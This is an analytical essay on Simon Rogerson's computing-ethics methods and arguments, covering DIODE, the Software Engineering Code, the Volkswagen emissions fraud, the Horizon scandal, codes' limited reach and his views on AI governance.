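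For example, a council might want a new housing benefit system. The tender requires the supplier to combine benefit records with council tax records and to go live on 1 April after two weeks of testing. Combining the records is a product issue because it affects every claimant's privacy for as long as the system runs. The two weeks of testing are a process issue because they tempt suppliers to promise what they know they cannot deliver. Sorting the issues this way helps to show that the council should change the requirements to address the first and the timetable to address the second.

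Rogerson valued the exercise because students considered a system at its outset. For a buyer, though, an invitation to tender comes fairly late. By then the council has already decided that it wants a system and roughly what kind, and it may find the invitation awkward to change once published. The exercise would be most useful if the council's own staff did it on a draft of the invitation.

The buyer must also decide whom to trust. Rogerson described three parties: vendors of hardware and software, developers of infrastructure and applications, and recipients. Recipients include clients, users and people affected indirectly, up to society as a whole. Each party has a two-way relationship with the other two. Following a definition by M. L. Smith, he said that trust is specific to a task and requires believing that the other party has both the competence and the motivation to do it. A customer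 may therefore trust a company to maintain an old system but not to build a new one.

Under this model, a buyer can check a supplier's competence and motivation separately. The software house that led the London contract had never built a dispatch system, which was a reason to doubt its competence, however willing it was. A very low price can raise doubts about motivation, since a supplier that is losing money has a reason to cut corners. But the model fits indirect recipients less well. An ambulance patient cannot check either quality or choose another supplier. Rogerson acknowledged a similar problem with personal data. He wrote that for 15 to 20 years, while the law caught up with business computing, individuals could rely only on the trustworthiness of the parties involved, and often found it lacking.

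### DIODE and dependencies mapping

SoDIS requires a project plan, so it is of little use for a technology that nobody has yet decided to apply. The BCS ethics panel kept receiving questions about such technologies. Its members thought the companies and officials who asked should work out the answers themselves, but found that most of them, like the panel, had no training in how to do so. Five members, including Rogerson, devised a method called DIODE. Harris, Duquenoy and colleagues published it in *Ethical Assessment of New Technologies* in 2011.

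Its name comes from its five steps. Suppose, again as an invented illustration, that a school is considering fingerprint readers to charge pupils for lunch:

1. Define questions. The school describes the system and states what it wants to know, such as whether it is fair to require a child's fingerprint for a meal.
2. Analyse issues. It identifies everyone whom the readers could foreseeably affect, consults them where appropriate, and examines risks and benefits in terms of both consequences and duties.
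3. Evaluate options. These go beyond yes and no. The school might go ahead but offer a card to any child who prefers one.
4. Determine a decision. The school looks again at minority interests, states its decision and reasons, and says what would make it reconsider, such as a police request for the data.
5. Explain it. The school tells the people concerned, and publishes the decision if it can.

DIODE has two channels, each with its own checklist. In the strategic channel, a government department or think tank might assess fingerprint readers in general and produce guidelines or proposals for regulation. The project channel is for a specific use, like the school's, and leads to changes in a specification or business plan. In the flowchart that connects them, the user checks whether anyone has recently assessed the technology as a whole before assessing a project. If nobody has, the user either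 does that general assessment first or decides to proceed without one.

To make sure that users considered more than costs and benefits, Harris and colleagues derived five areas of concern from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights: individual rights, education, non-discrimination, the environment and justice. They admitted that this left gaps. The Universal Declaration does not mention the environment, and both documents deal mainly with justice from the state, whereas new technologies often raise questions about a company's power over other companies or its customers.

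The DIODE checklists show how easily an ethical method can turn into form-filling. Each question has spaces for a tick or cross, initials and a date, but the form requires reasons only for a cross, so someone in a hurry will find it easier to tick. The method has some protection against this, since users must consider going back to earlier questions before they move on, and it includes wide consultation. In 2014 Rogerson listed "tick-box compliance" among the possible reasons why attention to ethics in computing seemed to be going backwards.

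Early testers liked the thinking behind DIODE, but all of them had some grounding in commercial ethics, so the tests left out the people who most needed help. Several testers doubted that people without this grounding could teach themselves the method. Harris and colleagues promised more guidance and wider testing, and accepted that users might need in-person training.

In dependencies mapping, which Rogerson, Wilford and Fairweather published in 2013 in work on personal health monitoring, an analyst draws a diagram of people, processes and objects and the different relationships among them, instead of starting from a list of stakeholders. The diagram uses a fixed vocabulary, and the analyst adds tables and commentary. For a heart monitor worn at home, the diagram might show that the patient's safety depends on a broadband connection, which in turn depends on a relative paying the bill. A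 list of stakeholders could easily omit the bill. The method helps people notice such dependencies, but they still have to decide what to do about them.

### The Software Engineering Code of Ethics

DIODE deals only with products. Its designers left practitioners' conduct to professional codes, and Rogerson had helped to write one of the best known, the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*. Two US professional bodies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, adopted it in 1999. Its eight principles concern the public, clients and employers, the product, professional judgment, management, the profession, colleagues, and engineers' duties to themselves, such as continuing to learn. Other organisations also adopted the code, including the Australian Computer Society, and it had been translated into nine languages by the time of Gotterbarn's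 chapter.

Practitioners can use the Code at any stage of a system's life. Rogerson's exercise with it concerned a system already in operation. Students read about its users' experiences and how the IT staff responded, decided whether anyone had broken the Code, and considered whether the breach was justified. He then gave them five questions drawn from the Code's preamble, each of which he linked to an ethical theory or test:

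| Question | Theory or test | The idea behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected by your work? | Utilitarian | Judge an act by its consequences for everyone |
| Are others being treated with respect? | Kantian | Never treat people merely as a means |
| How would the public view your decisions? | Publicity test | Be suspicious of an act you could not defend openly |
| How will the least empowered be affected? | Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls | Judge an arrangement by how the worst off fare |
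| Are your acts worthy of the model computing professional? | Virtue ethics | Do what a person of good character would do |

The questions are easy to remember, but they do not rank competing claims. The Code's preamble partly does, by making the health, safety and welfare of the public primary, so an engineer can say that safety comes before an employer's savings. That rule would not have been enough to decide what to do in London, where both haste and delay endangered patients.

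Rogerson ended some modules with student-organised seminars and formal debates. One motion was that people who preferred to deal with government offline should be forced to use online public services. He thought lectures by philosophers on the finer points of theory would only make technically minded students more resistant. Former students had contacted him about whistleblowing and told him that their ethics course had shaped their careers. This is encouraging, though students whom the course had not influenced were unlikely to contact him.

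N. Ben Fairweather, a colleague of Rogerson's at De Montfort, argued in a chapter that Bynum and Rogerson included in their textbook that an incomplete code is worse than none, because people may take anything it omits to be permitted, or at least unimportant. He was criticising "PAPA", Richard Mason's 1986 list of four ethical issues: privacy, accuracy, property and accessibility. The textbook's editors warned students against treating a code as a complete ethical algorithm, and Rogerson's exercise required students to look for a gap in the Code and write a new principle to fill it. This is a good answer for people who study the Code in this way, but it is less reassuring about a practitioner who looks up a rule, fails to find one and carries on.

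The other common complaint is that nobody enforces codes. Gotterbarn defended their use but called them "toothless tigers" in his chapter in Weckert and Lucas. A professional body can expel a member, but in most computing jobs an expelled member can keep working. He mentioned an aerospace firm that dismissed 28 software engineers for breaking its ethics policy. The engineers could easily find other jobs, and the firm was left short of staff.

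Gotterbarn replied that detailed rules, which are the easiest to enforce, go out of date almost as soon as they appear. The ACM had tried a stricter approach in the 1970s and moved in 1992 to a code that put education first. He thought education was more urgent, since over 30 per cent of respondents in an Australian study did not know of the Australian Computer Society's code. He also wanted professional bodies to publish the names of the members they expelled. He argued that if customers knew what good practice required and who had violated it, offenders would lose business, much as American parents stopped buying toys once they learned that the paint contained too much lead.

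The comparison is optimistic because a parent can avoid a named toy, while the buyer of a large system seldom knows who programmed it. Education also would not have been enough for the IMIS members who felt unable to refuse work. A programmer can cite the Code to a manager who wants to cut testing, but the manager may not belong to a professional body and so may have nothing to fear from one.

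## Volkswagen, compliance and AI, 2009 to 2026

Professional bodies have little hold over managers, and Rogerson argued that the law comes too late to make up for this. In his 2014 paper on preparing IT professionals, he drew the problem as a set of timelines. Existing law reflects social norms, which change very slowly, while a new technology changes much faster. Its ethical problems typically come to light only once people are using the first generation, and two more generations may appear before the debate about them is over. Legislators then need years to pass a law and bring it into force. Meanwhile the technology operates in one of Moor's policy vacuums, and the public depends on the people who build and run it. Rogerson thought this would always be the case, so practitioners have to act first.

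Rogerson's example was personal data. In 1951 the catering company J. Lyons & Co. built the first computer for business data processing, to manage the restocking of its tea shops. The data was local and impersonal. By 1972 business systems were common, and many processed data about people. The OECD issued privacy guidelines on 23 September 1980, and a European directive followed on 24 October 1995. Britain implemented the directive through the Data Protection Act 1998, which came into force on 1 March 2000, although some provisions did not take effect until October 2007.

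Rogerson left out some dates that fit his argument less well. Sweden had a national data protection law in 1973, and Parliament passed Britain's first Data Protection Act in 1984, giving people a right to see what organisations held about them on computer. The law was late and patchy, but during the 15 to 20 years he describes, people in Britain did not have to rely solely on the industry's good conduct. He correctly predicted that a new data protection regulation, which the European Commission had published in draft in January 2012, would take many years to implement. It took effect in May 2018.

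Rogerson (2019) went further in *Editorial*, a short essay headed "Computing by everyone for everyone", arguing that rules agreed after such a delay are likely to be ineffective because the technology has moved on. He gave AI governance as the latest example.

The European Union's AI Act supports the first half of this argument better than the second. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT only during the negotiations. The Commission's powers to enforce those rules began on 2 August 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, by which time companies had released several more generations of models. But the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The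 Act also requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Because duties like this apply to future models as well as current ones, the law can still work despite coming late, if the Commission is willing to enforce it.

Rogerson's timelines also do not fully support his conclusion. If the ethical problems of a technology usually appear only after people have begun to use it, the practitioners who build the first generation may not be able to foresee them. He therefore needs a way for practitioners to anticipate problems. SoDIS and DIODE are intended for this purpose, but how well they predict harm is still largely unknown.

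Weckert and Lucas reasoned much as Rogerson did, citing an Australian judge's remark that law marches "in the rear and limping a little" behind medical technology. They concluded that professional conduct matters most where regulation is difficult, but they thought it needed support from regulation, discipline and rewards such as promotion. They also noted evidence that many people in computing do not think of themselves as professionals.

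### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a harder case for Rogerson than the London ambulance system, because the software did what its owner wanted. In 2006 the company was designing a diesel engine for the American market, where stricter emission standards were due the following year. Its engineers could not meet the standards, so they developed software that recognised official emissions tests. During a test the car kept its nitrogen oxide emissions within the limit, but on the road it emitted far more. The deception became public in September 2015. In January 2017 the US Justice Department announced that Volkswagen would plead guilty to three criminal charges and pay a $2.8 billion penalty for the scheme, which involved about 590,000 cars sold in the United States. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill,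 2018) cites an estimate that the extra pollution caused 59 early deaths in that country alone.

Rogerson wrote about the Volkswagen case twice. His longer paper, from 2017, also covers the carmaker Tesla. In its abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, he attributes "unscrupulous or reckless actions" to the drive for efficiency and profit, and says that people often neglect ethics until an event causes public outcry.

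In the shorter article, published in March 2018, Rogerson compared Volkswagen's conduct with the Software Engineering Code and found that it broke eight clauses. Managers and engineers had approved unsafe software, kept quiet about the danger, deceived the public, described the software misleadingly and broken the law. They had also neglected the project's legal and environmental issues, failed to report those issues properly within the company, and not gone to outside authorities when internal reporting was useless. He applied the Code to everyone who planned, designed, programmed or implemented the software, whatever their job title. He also argued that the industry should treat emissions software as safety-critical because the pollution it controls can kill people.

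Rogerson's evidence is much stronger against the managers than against the software engineers. The Justice Department's account centres on two senior managers, one of whom authorised the project knowing that the cars could pass the American tests only by cheating. When some people raised concerns, the instructions were not to get caught and to destroy documents. Rogerson's case against the engineers rested partly on inference. He thought that a large team had probably worked on the software and had likely known about the cover-up. He conceded that it was unclear whether the engineers knew they were breaking the law, but said ignorance was no defence. That is too quick, at least as a moral judgment, because someone on a large project can write a routine that detects whether the steering wheel is moving without knowing what another team will use it for.

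The finding about reporting inside the company also looks harsh. According to McNamara and colleagues, software engineers did object to management but failed to take their objections to the authorities.

Rogerson's argument in the 1990s was mainly about people who caused harm because they had not considered the effects of their work widely enough. The senior people at Volkswagen would have learned little from a SoDIS analysis, since they already knew that the cars exceeded emissions limits and had designed the software around the regulator's test.

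### When managers want the wrong thing

The Volkswagen case suggests an obvious objection to Rogerson's approach, that ethical engineers can do little when their managers want something unethical. Commentators Rogerson cited described Volkswagen as an autocratic company that avoided dissent and replaced people who underperformed. It had a code of conduct, but critics argued that the clauses on secrecy and on promoting the company's interests encouraged concealment. Burmeister (2017), in *Professional ethics in the information age*, argued more generally that people had barely recognised how far corporate employment limits computing professionals' ability to practise ethically. Some IMIS members had reported such limits, saying they felt unable to refuse work.

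Rogerson accepted much of this. In 2018 he wrote that education would not be enough unless engineers also had adequate support, and in 2019 he argued that people in computing should be free to challenge ethically questionable orders without suffering for it. That is sensible, but it leaves open who would guarantee this freedom. Volkswagen's management would not have done so, and a professional body cannot reinstate someone who has been fired.

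Legislators can give whistleblowers some protection. Britain passed a law to do this in 1998, while Germany, Volkswagen's home, had no general law of this kind until 2023. Such a law also avoids the timing problem, because it protects the person who reports wrongdoing, whichever generation of technology is involved. Rogerson's remedy depends more on legislation than his timing argument implies.

But the objection can be taken too far. A nine-year fraud depends on many people staying silent, and one engineer with documents could have ended it much sooner. Neither the company's code of conduct nor the profession's had brought the fraud to light. University researchers found the discrepancy through independent road tests of emissions, and regulators pursued it.

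Rogerson later used the Post Office's Horizon accounting system as another example. Its faults produced false shortfalls in branch accounts, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of the people who ran the branches. In May 2023, in De Montfort University's *DMU expert on the five big issues facing digital technology*, he said virtuous action by everyone who developed, maintained and managed Horizon could have prevented the tragedy. That is true, but it doesn't explain why so few people acted virtuously. He came closer to an explanation later that year in *Practical digital ethics*, an article for BCS members, where he reported law professor Richard Moorhead's view that incentives in some of the contracts may have encouraged engineers at Fujitsu, the supplier, to act unethically. If so, the people who drafted the contracts had a chance to prevent some of the harm before any engineer faced a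 choice.

### Compliance and the reach of codes

A Volkswagen diesel on the test bench is a near-perfect example of what Rogerson calls superficial compliance. In 2019 he complained that a "compliance culture" had taken hold in industry and government and was stifling discussion of complicated ethical questions. He called superficial compliance "dangerously unethical", and repeated most of the passage in *Reimagining ethical digital technology*, an August 2022 article in Computer Weekly.

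Rogerson offered no measure of how common the problem is, and he did not distinguish between kinds of compliance. Volkswagen's employees obeyed their managers and its cars passed the emissions test, but the company broke the law. More discussion of ethics might have helped, and a test that was harder to cheat would have too. In 2017 the EU began to require emissions tests on the road as well as in the laboratory. Rogerson is right that people can satisfy a rule while defeating its purpose, but that can be a reason to write a better rule.

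Rogerson had publicly doubted how much professional codes achieve before his 2019 essay. In *Editorial*, Rogerson (2017) asked why so much unethical activity continued when there were so many excellent codes, and suggested that the professional bodies behind them reached too few people. He calculated that the combined membership of the ACM, BCS and the Australian Computer Society equalled 1.0 per cent of the estimated number of software developers worldwide. In 2019 he repeated the calculation with newer figures and added the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP). The four bodies' combined membership of about 690,000 equalled 3.09 per cent of the world's 18 million professional and 4.3 million hobbyist developers.

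The rise from 1.0 to 3.09 per cent comes mostly from including IFIP, so it is little evidence of whether the professional bodies were growing. IFIP is a federation of national societies, including the British and Australian ones, so the total probably counts some people twice. Rogerson acknowledged that he had assumed nobody belonged to more than one body, which makes 3.09 per cent a maximum for those four. He also acknowledged that the figure ignores who builds which systems and how important they are. It gives a member who designs air traffic control software the same weight as a hobbyist with a quiz app, although the member's work affects more people.

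There are other reasons not to treat the figure as a measure of influence. It omits the IEEE Computer Society, the ACM's partner in the Software Engineering Code, and people can learn about a code without joining a professional body. Of the 105 American professionals McNamara and colleagues questioned, 39 (37 per cent) knew that the ACM had a code of ethics, though this does not mean they followed it.

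Rogerson concluded that codes are important because they provide detail for planning, but that it is "folly" to suppose that they can end unethical practice on their own. He wanted accessible examples of good and bad practice, interactive case studies of failed systems, and a universal charter for computing that would underpin education from childhood. He wanted these because computing is no longer limited to trained professionals. For example, the youngest developer at Apple's conference in June 2019 was a ten-year-old boy.

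Rogerson seems to have kept his confidence in codes as a standard for judging conduct while losing some of it in their power to change conduct. Between the two editorials he published his clause-by-clause analysis of Volkswagen, in which he insisted that every software engineer must know and apply the Code. He also contributed to the ACM's revised general code of 2018. His audience changed more. He had once written for practitioners, whom employers and professional bodies could at least hold to account, and he was now addressing practically everyone. A universal charter would reach the hobbyists, but it would be even harder to enforce than the codes.

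### What happens when developers read a code

McNamara and colleagues tested whether a code of ethics changes what developers say they would do. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience, and asked each to imagine being a new lead developer at a fictional company. They told about half that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, and the others that it rested on the ACM's code, which they showed in a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas, several adapted from questions that programmers had posted online, and chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

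The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any of the 11, for either students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers counted only students in the code group who had opened the full text or spent at least 30 seconds on the background page.

One dilemma resembled Volkswagen's. The published counts imply that about two in five professionals would have written the test-evading software, whether or not they had seen the code of ethics (21 of the 49 who had seen it and 21 of the 56 who had not).

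The experiment does not prove that codes have no effect. With groups of about 50, it could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points. The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, and participants were responding to imaginary situations with nobody's job at stake. In other fields, several studies have found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others have found no effect. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that publishing a code, or mentioning it in an induction pack, will be enough. It is less relevant to Rogerson's classroom exercise with a code, which included group discussion.

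Nineteen of the students mentioned that they recognised the Volkswagen story, and none of them said they would write the software, compared with about a quarter of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggested that well-known cases might influence developers where a code does not, which would support Rogerson's later call for examples and case studies of failure. However, the researchers did not randomly assign students to know the story, and students who follow the news may differ from the rest in other ways. Those who remembered the story also knew that Volkswagen had been caught. They may have been wary of getting caught themselves, which would do less to deter them from a fraud that seemed unlikely to be discovered.

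SoDIS and DIODE have not had even this much of a test.

### Rogerson on AI

AI first appears in this part of Rogerson's work as one of several emerging technologies. From 2009 to 2011 the European Union funded ETICA, a project that tried to identify the ethical issues of technologies likely to become important over the next 10 to 15 years. Rogerson and Bernd Stahl, a colleague at De Montfort, wrote a chapter on the subject for Weckert and Lucas's collection. ETICA was proactive in the sense Rogerson recommended, and it was well timed, since ChatGPT appeared about a decade later. But studying a technology early does not give researchers any influence over the companies that later build it.

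By 2019 Rogerson thought the debate on AI governance was dragging on because there were so many opinions and vested interests, while AI kept developing. He concluded, as he usually did, that strategists, developers, operators and users all needed practical ethics.

Rogerson's August 2022 article for Computer Weekly came out three months before ChatGPT and does not mention AI, but it revises the timing argument in a way that matters for AI. He now wanted people to study social effects alongside technical development, so that early warnings could prompt legislation in time. He cited Britain's Online Safety Bill as a law that came too late for people who had already suffered online. In 2014 he had said that law would always lag, but he now thought it might not have to if education changed attitudes widely. He also listed 11 "spheres" in which an organisation should be active, from research and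 finance to politics and international partnerships, though the list is so broad that most large companies could claim to cover it already.

In May 2023 Rogerson called AI the latest technological "bandwagon" and complained that suppliers and politicians were promoting it as the first choice for many problems, with little attention to the long term. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems. Rogerson welcomed the letter, writing "The technological bandwagon has been challenged!", but the leading companies did not pause.

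Rogerson's most specific proposal about AI concerns provenance, a record of where information came from and who altered it. He called for such a record in search engines in 2005, without success, and in 2023 he supported a similar call for generative AI, so that people could decide how far to trust its output. Such a record is useful for a photograph or a news report, which has an origin and a history of edits, though even a perfect record would not show that the original was true. It is harder to apply to a chatbot's answer, which may draw on patterns from a vast number of documents and have no single source to trace.

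Rogerson also tried to reach the general public. In *Imagine!*, the last book of a trilogy on ethical digital technology, Rogerson (2023) used pictures, poems and stories to introduce the subject. *Reimagining digital technology for everybody* explained the idea behind the trilogy, that "we are all technologists to a lesser or greater degree". He hoped it would, among other things, encourage people to favour the reversible over the irreversible. That rule would be hard for an AI company to follow, because it cannot recall a model once it has released the files for anyone to download.

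In September 2024, Rogerson gave an online lecture, *Ethical Digital Technology*. Its abstract (FS Club, 2024) described AI adoption as the latest step in a "seemingly unstoppable" evolution driven by commerce and politics. The slides (Rogerson, 2024) still included his distinction between process and product.

Rogerson's latest statement on AI appears to be an article of January 2025, first published by The Conversation and reprinted as Stuff's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In it he asked what Ada Lovelace, Alan Turing, George Orwell, Norbert Wiener and Stephen Hawking might have made of AI. He took from Lovelace the warning that people first overrate a new technology and then underrate it. Wiener had warned against selfishly exploiting untested technology. Rogerson blamed this practice for many disastrous IT failures and feared the same could happen with something much more powerful.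 He also wrote that AI models were not really thinking, but building sentences from mathematical probabilities. This describes how language models produce text, but it doesn't settle what they can do or how much harm they might cause.

The article is a general warning that gives AI developers and buyers no method to follow. But by then Rogerson had joined the ethics committee attached to West Midlands Police's data analytics lab. This role is closer to what he had recommended since the 1990s, because such a committee can question a particular system while analysts are still working on it.
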